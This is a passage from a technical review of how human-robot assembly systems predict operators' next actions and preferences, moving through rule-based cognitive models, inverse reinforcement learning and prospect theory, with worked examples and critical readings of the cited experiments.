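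The calculation starts from the mismatch between where a rule set would put the next brick and where participants put it. It splits the results into many small groups, finds the average group's share of the total mismatch, and subtracts that share from 100%. Splitting the same results into more groups would raise the score. In the first experiment, even the robot with no human rules scores about 92%. For the carburettor, the scores are 96.0% with no human rules, 95.3% with strict rules and 96.1% with human sequences.

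The thesis's tables also make it possible to count how often participants put the part where the robot with human sequences would have put it:

| | Reported accuracy | Placements that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Bricks, first experiment | 96.7% | about 70% |
| Bricks, second experiment | 98.4% | 87% |
| Carburettor | 96.1% | 64% |

Most cases had five possible positions and one had six, so these rates are far better than guessing. But a person who wrongly predicts the robot's next move three times in ten cannot safely stop watching it.

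The accuracy score in the thesis is one minus each rule set's share of the total mismatch, so it is useful only for comparing sets within an experiment. Even that comparison has a problem in the first experiment, because the thesis appears to count each misplaced brick once for human sequences but twice for the other sets, at the position where the brick should have gone and at the one where it went. Counting errors the same way for every set almost eliminates the lead of human sequences over the strict rules. In the second experiment the counting is consistent, and human sequences have a large advantage with bricks but practically none over the set with no human rules with the carburettor.

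Much of the agreement with bricks also seems to come from participants' existing habits. In the second experiment, eight groups of 15 people made predictions after watching the robot build without human rules. In seven of these groups, between 53% and 80% chose the position that human sequences would have produced, even though nothing in the robot's behaviour pointed to it. People apparently assume that a robot will build as they would until they learn otherwise. This is a good reason to give the robot a human-like building order, at least where the order doesn't affect the product.

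The experiments did not include a robot with a regular but unhuman order, such as the left-to-right arm mentioned earlier, which would have tested this idea better than one that chose positions at random. Nobody could reliably predict the random robot, so the results do not show whether the benefit came from being human-like or from being consistent.

### Weighing human-like order against other aims

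The cognitive control unit plans only one step ahead, so it can choose a step that blocks a later one. For example, a robot with a two-finger gripper may be able to place a component only if two opposite sides of it are free. If the robot follows the neighbour rule at every step, it may close off the last gap, and the operator then has to fit the final component by hand. Faber and colleagues therefore added a planner that considers the whole assembly.

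Before work starts, the planner simulates taking the finished product apart. It removes any component that has nothing on top of it, then repeats this with what remains. Reversing these removals gives every valid order of assembly. The planner stores these orders as a graph, in which each node is a partly built product and each link adds one component.

During assembly, every link has a basic cost plus a penalty for each rule that its step breaks. The planner deletes links that break an absolute rule, then searches for the lowest-cost routes from the current state to the finished product. It passes the possible next steps to Soar, with higher preferences for those on lower-cost routes, and Soar makes the final choice.

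Suppose each step costs 1, breaking the neighbour rule costs 2 and a manual step costs an extra 5. Three components remain. Starting with A respects the neighbour rule throughout, but the operator must fit the last component by hand, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8. Starting with B breaks the neighbour rule once and lets the robot do everything, for a total of 3 + 2 = 5. The planner therefore favours B. If a manual step cost only 1 extra, the totals would be 4 and 5, and it would favour A. (These costs are invented.)

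Faber and colleagues tested the planner in computer simulations with a simulated operator and 30 products of 4 to 24 cubes. The planner significantly reduced the number of manual steps. The paper does not make clear whether the best result was a reduction *by* 79.7% or *to* 79.7% of the original number. It describes the absolute reduction as "not very high", and the products were small. The remaining manual steps came later and closer together. For some products, they nearly all came at the same point in the assembly, which would let an operator do something else in the meantime.

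The simulations counted the operator's steps but did not measure how strenuous they were. They also could not measure how overriding the neighbour rule affects the robot's predictability. An operator who expects A will be surprised when the robot takes B to avoid a problem six steps later, and the reduction in manual work may not justify the surprise.

The planner also needs a lot of computing power. A flat product with 24 components that can be placed in any order has 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible states, whereas a tower of 24 has only 25. Faber and colleagues acknowledge that memory would be a problem for larger products. Soar also slows down, because it considers every available component in every possible position.

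### Simulating what a teammate might be thinking

Rules like those from Aachen predict one action. When the operator does something else, the robot can detect that its prediction was wrong, but not why. ACT-R can be used to investigate the reason, because it can produce several actions from similar starting points.

In ACT-R, only one production rule fires at a time. When several match, the program compares their utilities, which in a classic version of the theory are

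$$U = PG - C$$

where *P* is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal and *C* is the expected cost. Both *G* and *C* are in units of time. Suppose the goal is worth 20 seconds. Fitting A has a 95% chance of success and costs 4 seconds, so its utility is 15. Fitting B has an 85% chance and costs 3 seconds, so its utility is 14. ACT-R adds random noise to these values before choosing the higher one. With a suitable amount of noise, it would choose A about three times in four and B the rest of the time. It also adjusts its estimates of *P* and *C* with experience.

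*Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, 2011) describes a robot that creates several alternative models of a teammate who does something unexpected. Each model changes either what the person knows or believes, or the path they take through the task. The robot simulates each model to see which would have led to the observed action, and selects the most likely explanation.

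At the bench, the operator might reach for B when the robot expected A. Three simulations of the operator end with that choice, but each calls for a different response. In one, the operator believes that the glue under A is still wet. If it has set, the robot should say so. In another, the operator hasn't noticed that A has arrived, so the robot should point it out. In the third, the operator has the same information as the robot, but the rule for B happened to be selected, so the robot should fetch A without comment.

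This goes further than the entropy measure in Nikolaidis and Shah's cross-training experiment, which could not distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. In an experiment by Hiatt and colleagues, people judged a robot that looked for an explanation to be a more natural and intelligent teammate than one that said nothing or one that only pointed out the difference between expected and actual behaviour. However, these judgements were about the robot's manner, and a plausible explanation can be wrong. The method is also limited to explanations that its simulations can produce. If no rule or belief in the model concerns a sore shoulder, the robot will never infer that the operator took B because A was too far away.

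### New products and different people

Hand-written rules need very little data. The Aachen rules came from a study of 16 people, and Faber and colleagues point out that Soar, unlike a neural network, needs no training data, which is convenient in a factory whose products keep changing. The rules are also easy to understand. If the robot keeps taking A, an engineer can trace this to the neighbour rule and change it or switch it off, and the operator can learn the rule from a one-sentence explanation.

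Transferring the rules to a new product can take a lot of work, as it did for the carburettor. Bricks have obvious layers and neighbours, but the screws on a carburettor do not, so Susanto had to decide how the rules applied to them. The first version started with the top screw and went clockwise. Mechanics, however, tighten the second screw diagonally opposite the first, to hold the part in place and keep it balanced. About 70% of the participants had a professional education in engineering, and some of them expected this diagonal order. Susanto switched to it, partly because it matched the participants' predictions better. The correction was sensible, but the carburettor results are therefore not an independent test of the rule. People without engineering training might have found the clockwise order more natural.

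The same set of rules also has to describe everyone. With bricks in the second experiment, all 15 of the younger Germans put the next brick in the position expected from human sequences, for both of the models they saw. With the second of the two partly built carburettors, only 14 of the 30 Germans made the expected choice. A rule that fits fewer than half of the people it is meant to describe is a poor guide to what any one of them will do, even if no other rule fits more people.

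An engineer could write separate rules for each operator, but rules are still poorly suited to describing someone who usually takes the adjoining part unless it is too far away. The engineer would need a probability for "usually" and a distance threshold for "too far" that differs from person to person. To find that threshold, the engineer would have to watch the operator make many choices, and a robot could use the same observations to estimate directly how much weight the operator gives to adjacency and to distance.

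## Inferring an operator's preferences from choices

Robotics researchers most often use the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann or softmax model, to describe how an operator weighs adjacency against distance. In this model, people choose better options more often than worse ones. An engineer who knows an operator's utilities can use the model to predict the operator's choices. A robot can also use it in reverse to estimate the utilities from the choices, which engineers call inverse reinforcement learning.

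### From utilities to probabilities

The noisy-rational model gives an action *a* the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta U(a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta U(b))}$$

*U*(*a*) is the utility of action *a*, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The exponential turns every utility into a positive number and gives extra weight to the higher ones. The sum covers every action *b* in the choice set, including *a*, so the probabilities add up to 1.

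The remaining symbol, β, describes how reliably the operator picks the better option. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) calls it the rationality coefficient and attributes the noise in people's choices to constraints such as limited time. When β is 0, the operator picks at random, and as β increases, they pick the option with the highest utility more often.

Suppose an operator gives a part 2 points for adjoining the last one and takes off 1 point for every metre of reach. Part A adjoins and is 0.6 m away, so *U*(A) = 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Part B does not adjoin and is 0.2 m away, so *U*(B) = −0.2. With β = 1,

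$$P(A) = \frac{e^{1.4}}{e^{1.4}+e^{-0.2}} = \frac{4.06}{4.06+0.82} = 0.83$$

With β = 0.5, the probability falls to 0.69. If β is positive, the better option always gets the higher probability, so the model cannot represent someone who regularly prefers the worse one, as people sometimes do when a choice involves risk.

The scale of the utilities matters in the noisy-rational model, though it would not if the operator always took the part with the highest score. Multiplying every utility by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so choices reveal only the product of the two. An operator who cares a lot about adjacency but chooses carelessly can therefore be indistinguishable from one who cares a little and chooses carefully. This does not affect predictions of the next part, since both operators behave the same way, but it matters if the robot has to judge whether a choice of B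 was a slip.

### Updating beliefs about the operator

Now suppose the robot doesn't know what the operator cares about and considers two types. The adjacency type is the operator just described. The reach type ignores adjacency and takes off 3 points per metre, so *U*(A) = −1.8 and *U*(B) = −0.6, and this operator picks A with a probability of only 0.23. The robot initially thinks the two types equally likely, and then the operator takes A. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

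$$P(\text{adjacency type}\mid A) = \frac{0.5\times 0.83}{0.5\times 0.83+0.5\times 0.23} = 0.78$$

To predict the next choice, the robot averages the predictions for the two types, weighted by the probability it assigns to each type. In the table, the operator faces the same choice each time.

| Choices observed so far | Probability of the adjacency type | Predicted probability that A comes next |
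|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| A | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| A, then A | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| A, then B | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Two choices are enough to make the robot fairly confident, but only because it considered just two types of operator. It would still assign an operator who picks parts by colour to one of these types. The calculation also assumes that the operator's type stays fixed, so it needs changes to follow intentions that shift during the work.

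Engineers can find realistic operator types by grouping people who have already done the job. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) did this automatically with recordings of human teams, and defined a person's type by their preferences about some of the robot's actions. *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues, 2021) used two levels of grouping for people who assembled IKEA furniture, because people can agree on the order of the main stages but differ in the order of the steps within them. Using two levels improved predictions and, in an online experiment, made the work more efficient.

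The robot can match a new operator to one of these types after a few choices. But someone must have built the same product before, preferably many people in many ways. This rules out one-off products such as satellites and is awkward for factories that change their products often.

### Estimating the weights directly

The robot can also search for the weights that make the operator's recorded choices as probable as possible, instead of choosing between ready-made types. It starts with a guess, such as 2 points for adjacency and −1 per metre, and compares the guess's predictions with what the operator did. With these weights, the predicted chance that the operator takes A, the adjoining part, is 83%. If the operator does take A, the observed adjacency is 1, slightly more than the expected 0.83, so the robot raises that weight. The expected reach was 0.83 × 0.6 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.53 m, but the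 operator reached 0.6 m, so the robot also makes the penalty for distance slightly smaller. It repeats this for all the recorded choices until the expected averages for adjacency and reach match the observed ones.

The choices must also vary enough to determine the weights. Suppose the operator has faced the original choice 100 times and taken A 70 times. A weight of 1.25 for adjacency and a penalty of 1 per metre fit this record, but so do a weight of 2.05 and a penalty of 3. More observations of the same choice won't distinguish these two pairs of values, so the robot has to observe the operator choosing between parts at other distances.

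In assembly, an operator may take a part now for the sake of a later step, so the robot has to treat a whole sequence of actions as one choice. A common method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, makes the probability of a sequence proportional to the exponential of its total utility, at least when each action has only one possible result. It adjusts the utility weights until the sequences it predicts have the same average features as the ones people demonstrated. Many probability distributions could meet that condition, and the method picks the most random one to avoid adding further assumptions about the operator.

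In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) use six features that make sense for almost any product. Two record whether an action uses the same part or the same tool as the previous action. The other four describe whether someone does the physically or mentally demanding actions early or late. Nemlekar and colleagues represent a preference for leaving hard work until late by multiplying the effort of each action by the fraction of the task completed.

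Suppose a job has a heavy action with an effort of 5 and a light action with an effort of 1, and the model uses a feature that adds half the effort of the first action to the full effort of the second. Doing the heavy action last gives a total of 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 5.5, and doing it first gives 0.5 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 3.5. If the operator gives this feature a weight of 1, the model predicts that they do the heavy action last with a probability of 0.88. With a weight of 0, both orders are equally likely and the expected total is 4.5. If the operator then demonstrates the heavy-last order, their total is higher than expected, so the robot raises the weight. However, no finite weight makes the expected total reach 5.5, so the best-fitting weight after a single demonstration is infinite. Engineers need to stop the calculation early or penalise large weights, and the resulting weight depends partly on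 how they do so.

### Learning from a short task

Demonstrating a preferred order on every new product would be tedious for the operator. Nemlekar and colleagues therefore asked whether a robot could learn someone's weights from a short task and use them on a longer one. In their study, 19 students working without a robot assembled a small practice model in six steps and a model aeroplane in 17. They had time to plan each assembly and rated how much physical and mental effort each action took. The software learned from the practice assembly and then predicted each action in the aeroplane assembly.

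The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for picking at random among the available actions. But using the same features with random weights gave 82.8%. Most of the success therefore came from the features and the constraints on the order, and little from what the software had learned about the individual. The learned weights were more useful at the start, when there were three possible actions. They correctly predicted the first action of 11 of the 19 participants (58%), compared with about a third for random weights. Towards the end of any assembly, so few actions remain that almost any method will predict well.

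In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) added a real robot that fetched the parts. Each of 18 students did the practice task once and then built the aeroplane twice. In one build, a proactive robot predicted the next action and moved to the parts before the student asked for them, while in the other a reactive robot waited for a command. Both robots delivered parts only after the student confirmed them on a screen.

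The proactive robot also learned during the work. Whenever a student did something unexpected, it combined the actions it had seen with simulated ways of finishing the job, based on its current weights, and then fitted the weights again. Afterwards, the researchers used the recordings to test what each component contributed:

| Starting weights | Updated during the work? | Next actions predicted correctly |
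|---|---|---|
| From the practice task | Yes | 81.8% |
| Random | Yes | 79.2% |
| From the practice task | No | 76.9% |

Both differences from the full system were statistically significant but small. Over 17 steps, starting from the practice task added about half a correct prediction per aeroplane, and updating added just under one.

Students waited an average of 174 seconds with the proactive robot and 184 seconds with the reactive one, a difference of 5%, or about half a second per step. A wrong prediction delayed the robot because it had to return to its starting position before going for the right part. Total assembly time did not differ significantly, averaging about 590 seconds with either robot. Nemlekar and colleagues attribute this to the large variation in how fast unskilled participants worked.

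Fourteen of the 18 students nevertheless preferred the proactive robot. On a seven-point scale, they rated its intelligence at 5.4, against 3.4 for the reactive robot. Their trust in the two robots did not differ significantly, perhaps because neither could deliver a part they had not confirmed. Some of the preference may be due to the screen, where the proactive system preselected the predicted parts and saved the students some clicks. The study did not include a proactive robot that started with random weights. Judging by the accuracy figures, such a robot might have saved nearly as much time without any practice task.

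The choice of practice task also matters. In *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) observe that many sets of weights lead to the same demonstration, and call such weights behaviourally equivalent. The two operators in the first section with a *w* of 5 and 50 are an example, since both took A at the original bench. The robot needs to tell them apart only if the real job includes a choice on which they would differ. A good practice task therefore only has to separate weights that lead to different behaviour in the real job. In simulations, a two-action practice task chosen this way sometimes led to better predictions than a four-action task that revealed more about the weights overall.

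Nemlekar and colleagues tested this with 19 people who built the aeroplane with a robot arm. Predictions were 81% correct after a well-chosen practice task and 75% correct after a poorly chosen one. In the poor task, all the actions that needed the same tool also used the same part, so a person who kept using the screwdriver might have preferred to keep the same tool or to stay with the same part. In a separate online game, 22 people completed one short task in any order they liked and another in a fixed order. Predictions were 42% correct after the free-order task and 36% correct after the fixed-order task, even though the fixed order could not reveal anything about a person's preferences. The researchers noticed that many of the online participants changed their preferences between tasks, a problem that a better practice task cannot solve.

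### Demonstrations without weights

A robot can also learn from demonstrations without estimating preferences. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction-Based Human-Robot Collaboration in Assembly Tasks Using a Learning from Demonstration Model*, trained a neural network on overhead video of people fitting seats to a scale-model vehicle. Workers can install the three seat holders in any order, then the three seats in any order. The network uses recent video to generate predicted images of what will happen next, and a second network identifies the part the worker will need.

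Six people assembled the seats with this predictive robot and with one that fetched parts when asked aloud. With the predictive robot, the workers' idle time was 34.5% lower, the robot's idle time was 58% lower, and the three-to-four-minute job took 36 seconds less on average.

These savings are much larger than the 5% in the aeroplane study, but the comparison was easier to win because the robot that took spoken requests had to wait for an online speech-recognition service. Zhang and colleagues report that the second network identifies parts in images with over 99% accuracy, but they don't report how often the robot predicted the right next part. Their system also has no weights for an engineer to inspect or carry over to another product.

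### Which jobs people want for themselves

Operators also have preferences about who does what. In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni give the example of someone who unloads a dishwasher with a robot but does not trust it with the glasses. That person would like to handle the glasses and leave the cutlery to the robot.

Zhao and colleagues' method adds up three scores: one for getting the job done, one for how well each action suits the robot, and one for how much the person likes doing each action. The robot knows the first two and has to infer the third. It considers several possible sets of preferences and updates their probabilities after each action, as in the example with the two types of operator. The main difference is that the robot judges the person's options by assuming that the person expects it to respond in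 the best possible way, so a person may start on a heavy object because they count on the robot to take the other end. This makes it a second-order model, like the one You and colleagues used for their repair task.

An information-seeking version of the robot also steers the work towards situations where the person's next choice will reveal the most. In a pilot study, five people cleared objects from a simulated workspace with four different robots. In the final round, teams achieved 86% of the best possible score with the information-seeking robot and 72% with the version that did not seek information. They achieved 62% with a robot that used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn one combined score, and 48% with one that relied on people teaching it deliberately.

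These figures are only suggestive because they come from five participants, and Zhao and colleagues did not test them statistically. In their larger set of simulations, seeking information made no significant difference. The simulated robots also had an easier problem than a factory robot would, because they knew the possible preference values in advance and only had to work out which value belonged to which object.

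### Getting more from each choice

Recent methods are designed to learn more from fewer choices, often by having the robot ask the operator questions. An answer is most useful when the candidate explanations predict different answers. If parts A and B both lay 0.2 m from the operator's hand, an operator of the adjacency type would take A with a probability of 0.88, and one of the reach type with a probability of 0.5. One choice of A would then raise the probability of the adjacency type to only 0.64, compared with 0.78 in the original layout. A robot that can place the parts can therefore learn more from the operator's choice by moving one of them first.

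*CRED* (2026) applies this idea to comparisons between robot movements, and designs the surroundings as well as the movements that people compare. In its user study, 25 people repeatedly chose between two robot trajectories in a tabletop task and a navigation task. The researchers compared the inferred preferences with known correct answers and asked participants how easy the choices were, because informative choices may be difficult to make. They told participants that routes across grass might use more energy, and they suspect that a few unusual results came from people who did not follow the instructions. Preferences that come partly from instructions provide a cleaner but less realistic test than those a worker has developed over years at a bench.

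Questions take up the operator's time, so the robot also has to decide whether to ask. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that faces a series of tasks and can ask a person to teach it a skill, state a preference or help with the task. The robot plans its requests to minimise the person's total effort over the series. A question about the preferred order may not be worth asking for a single product but could be if the answer applies to the next twenty.

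### When the robot leaves out what matters

Inverse reinforcement learning can explain choices only in terms of the features an engineer has supplied. Suppose the operator takes B three times because the glue under A is still wet, but the robot's model includes only adjacency and reach. The robot assigns the reach type a probability of 82% after the first B and 99% after the third. When the glue has set, the robot will still predict with high confidence that the operator will take B.

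Something similar happened in the first aeroplane study. The software had learned that one participant liked to do mentally demanding actions early, so it predicted that they would soon screw on a propeller hub, but they left it until the end. Based on written comments, Nemlekar and colleagues suspect that this participant feared breaking the propellers during the remaining work, which none of the software's six features represented.

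More data can worsen a robot's performance when its model omits a feature that matters to the operator. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) simulated 500 people who each gave a robot one demonstration and then answered ten questions about their preferences. When the robot's model included only two of the three relevant features, its performance got worse as people answered more questions, because it treated every answer as information about those two.

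One remedy is to let the operator identify the missing feature. In a follow-up to the 2023 study, Nemlekar and colleagues removed "keep the same part" from the robot's list of features. If an action came more than three steps earlier or later than predicted, the robot showed the person a list of possible features and asked whether one of them mattered. With ten new participants, this raised accuracy from 71% to 84%, or about two more correct predictions per aeroplane. This was the largest improvement in these aeroplane experiments, although the researchers had created the gap themselves and included the right answer in the list. In their simulations, adding features without first checking for large errors made predictions worse, so engineers cannot solve the problem by supplying every possible feature.

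A feature in the robot's model can also matter more in some situations than in others. *Context Matters* (2025) gives the example of a person who cares about safety and wants a robot to keep its distance from a stove when it is hot, but has no reason to mind the robot being close when it is cold. The person's desire for safety is the same in both cases. At the bench, an extra 40 cm of reach may barely affect the operator's choice when the part is a washer, but decide it when the part is a 5 kg casting. A robot that learned from washers would underestimate how much the operator minds reaching for the casting, unless its model includes how weight changes the importance of reach.

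### Options the operator did not have

The sum in the noisy-rational formula covers the choice set, so the robot also has to know which options the operator had. If a box hides part A from the operator, both types would take B with certainty because it is the only option they can see. The choice then gives no evidence about the operator's type, and the robot should leave its beliefs at 50:50. A robot that can see A from above and assumes that the operator can too will wrongly raise the probability of the reach type to 82%.

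*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the problem with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging was all they noticed. An observer who thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across a grid with patches of lava to a robot that made various wrong assumptions about which routes they had considered. Most of these errors did no harm, because the robot's beliefs did not change enough to alter its own route. The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered the best route and also left out routes that the person had considered. In extreme cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the person's actual preferences.

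If the operator picks an option outside the robot's list, the mistake is obvious, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on safe behaviour. The robot gets no such warning when the operator has overlooked an option that is on the list. Hiatt and colleagues' method of simulating a teammate who lacks some information could help in that case.

An operator may see an option but be unable to take it. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, point out that a person who leaves a bulky object to the robot may be following a strategy or may be unable to lift it. Their program lists what a partner might be able or unable to do, simulates how the team would behave in each case, and keeps the explanations that match the partner's actual behaviour. It can then apply what it has learned to a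 different task, because a person who cannot lift a heavy box will still be unable to lift it when the task changes.

The program was tested on 225 recordings of 15 people playing *Overcooked*, a cooking video game. People often did not follow the plan that the program considered best, so comparing their actions with a single plan gave poor estimates. Comparing their actions with a variety of reasonable plans gave substantially better estimates. The program did not play alongside these people, so the test does not show whether the estimates would have made it a better partner.

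### Counting similar options twice

A choice set can also be wrong because of how an engineer lists the options. Suppose B is one of three identical screws in a tray. If the robot treats "take a screw" as one option, the adjacency type takes A with probability 0.83. If it lists each screw separately, the sum in the formula contains three copies of B, and the probability of A drops to 0.62 even though the operator and the bench are the same.

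In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to the formula's origins in the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's work on choices between clearly different things. They tested the standard formula with 80 people recruited online. One group chose between a route to the left of an obstacle and an equally long one to the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group chose from the same two routes plus two more on the right. The formula predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did.

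Bobu and colleagues correct the formula by dividing each option's exponential by a measure of how much the option resembles every option in the set, including itself. Each of three identical screws then counts as a third of an option, and the probability of A returns to 0.83. For the routes, the corrected formula predicted that 47.5% would go left, which did not differ significantly from the observed share. This result is better evidence that the uncorrected formula was wrong than that the 47.5% figure is right. Support for the exact figure is weak because the second group had only 37 people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half.

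If screws are identical, an engineer can avoid the problem by listing them as one option. Left and right seat holders are harder because they are similar in shape but go in different places. The engineer has to decide which features make two parts similar, and an operator who cares about the side of the vehicle may not consider the two holders similar.

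## Modelling risk, framing and systematic error

In the noisy-rational model, every departure from the best option is a random error, so the model cannot represent a consistent bias towards a worse option.

Suppose an operator can fit a subassembly in two ways. The careful method always saves 3 minutes compared with the standard procedure. The quick method saves 4 minutes, but it works only 80% of the time and otherwise saves nothing. On average it saves 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 minutes, so an operator who cares only about average time should prefer the quick method.

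Suppose that 80 out of 100 operators choose the careful method. With minutes as utilities and β = 1, the noisy-rational model predicts that only 45% will. Reducing β to 0 raises that figure only to 50%. A negative β would match this one choice, but the model would then predict that operators prefer saving 1 minute to saving 3.

### Gains, losses and distorted probabilities

Cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which people weigh losses above gains and distort probabilities, can represent this bias. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe choices with two functions. The first gives the value of a gain or loss *x*:

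$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

A person measures gains and losses from a reference point, the outcome they regard as neutral. When α is below 1, each extra minute matters a little less than the one before. When λ is above 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size.

The second function turns the probability *p* of an outcome into a decision weight:

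$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

At typical values of γ, people give unlikely outcomes more weight than their probability and likely outcomes less. These weights describe how people choose rather than what they believe, so someone can know that a method works 80% of the time and still act as though the chance were lower.

To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble for money and a sure amount. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

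With these values, the careful method scores 3<sup>0.88</sup> = 2.63. The quick method scores

$$w(0.8)\times 4^{0.88}=0.607\times 3.387=2.06$$

so the theory predicts the careful method. The probability weighting is what tips the balance: with an accurate weight of 0.8, the quick method would score 2.71 and win. An engineer can put these scores into the noisy-rational formula in place of the minutes, which keeps the randomness but centres it on the biased choice. With β = 2.4, the formula then gives the careful method a probability of 80%.

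The reference point also explains framing effects, in which describing the same outcomes differently changes people's choices. Suppose a supervisor has told the operator to expect to save 4 minutes. The careful method now counts as a certain loss of 1 minute, which scores −2.25. The quick method carries a 20% chance of losing 4 minutes, which scores −2.25 × 0.257 × 3.387 = −1.96. The operator now prefers the quick method, although neither method has changed.

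The word "cumulative" refers to how the theory handles several possible gains. Suppose a method saves 4 minutes half the time, 2 minutes 30% of the time and otherwise nothing. The weight for 4 minutes is *w*(0.5) = 0.42. The weight for 2 minutes is *w*(0.8) − *w*(0.5) = 0.19, the extra weight from including the next-best outcome. An earlier version of the theory weighted each probability separately, which could give a gamble a higher score than one that was better in every respect.

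In Tversky and Kahneman's study of 25 students, 88% of choices were risk-averse for gains with a probability of at least 50%, and 87% were risk-seeking for losses in the same range. Both tendencies reversed at probabilities of 10% or less. Individually, 22 of the students showed this full pattern. The students' exact valuations were much less stable. When they faced the same gamble in two sessions, the amounts they considered equivalent to it had an average correlation of only .55. A robot would need many choices to estimate one operator's parameters, and people may not weigh gains and losses of working time as they do those of money.

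### Yellow lights and unstable towers

Kwon and colleagues compared cumulative prospect theory with the noisy-rational model in driving and in a task shared with a robot. In the driving task, 30 people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket if the light turned red, or stop and pay a fine for returning the car late. The chance of a red light was 5% or 95%, and people had either 8 seconds or unlimited time to decide. Depending on the question, they were told the probability, given past results such as a red light for 19 of the previous 380 cars, or told only that there was "some probability" of a red light.

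Most people stopped in every condition, which was the better choice when the chance of a red light was 95% but the worse one when it was 5%. In separate questions where one option was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time, so the bias mattered mainly when the options were close.

Kwon and colleagues measured each model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the share of people who chose each action, *P*(*a*), with the share that the model predicts, *Q*(*a*):

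$$D_{KL}=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the model's predictions match people's choices exactly. If 80% of people stop and the model predicts 50%, it is 0.19. Scores are the logarithm of the divergence, so lower is better. Cumulative prospect theory averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. The two did about equally well when the light usually turned red. Cumulative prospect theory's whole advantage came from the 5% condition, where people chose the worse option.

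In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Fifty people watched videos of both kinds of tower and said online which they would build. They overwhelmingly chose the stable one. Cumulative prospect theory scored −8.7 on their choices and the noisy-rational model −1.3, where lower is better. If these scores are natural logarithms, a model that predicted an even split would score −1.3 when about 85% of people chose the same tower.

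These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Kwon and colleagues fitted and scored both models on the same choices, and the noisy-rational model has one adjustable parameter while cumulative prospect theory has several, enough to match almost any split between two options. The significance tests compared 30 sampled sets of model parameters, not individual participants, so they do not show whether the result would hold for other people.

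Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters would have predicted the wrong tower. If a collapse counts as zero points, the stable tower scores 13.96 and the unstable one 15.66, because the theory overweights the 20% chance of success. The theory fitted the stackers only after the researchers adjusted its parameters to them.

Kwon and colleagues then had the robot plan with each model. Ten people practised ten times and built one more tower with each version of the robot. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for a cup that the person wanted and then had to replan. With the other robot, people finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance. They also rated the work as more efficient, but their preference for that robot was only marginally significant (p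 < .07).

The experiment shows that a better prediction can improve shared work. A robot that only counted which tower people usually built would have reached for the same cups, so the experiment does not show that the robot needed prospect theory to make that prediction.

A smaller maze study by the same team was a fairer test of the theory. Seventeen people played two games with uncertain rewards, and the researchers fitted each person's parameters on one game and tested them on the other. Cumulative prospect theory explained the second game significantly better. In that game, 12 of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points. The gamble was worth only 1.25 points on average, but Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters predict this choice, giving the gamble a value of 2.24 and the certain points 1.84.

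All of these tests relied on the researchers knowing the rewards and probabilities. A robot at a real bench would first have to learn how often the quick method fails and what the operator believes about it.

### Ten seconds to answer a drone

*Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory* (de Souza, Chanel and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 20 graduate students each supervised three drones through a screen. One group had eight first-aid kits for eight earthquake victims, and the other had eight containers for rock samples from Mars. Each person did ten missions of about three minutes. When a drone found something, it asked whether to use a kit or container, and the operator had 10 seconds to say yes or no, with silence counted as no. The operators never learned whether a kit had helped anyone or a rock was any good.

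The drones framed the same odds in two ways. One message might give a 60% chance that the kit would be useful, and another a 40% chance that it would be wasted. Across 1,982 answers, operators were significantly more likely to say yes to the positive wording, but the estimated effect was small, raising a 50% chance of a yes only to 56%. Operators also said yes more often when the odds were better and when they had already used more of their supplies. They seemed more likely to say yes in the earthquake mission, but the evidence for that was weak (p < .1).

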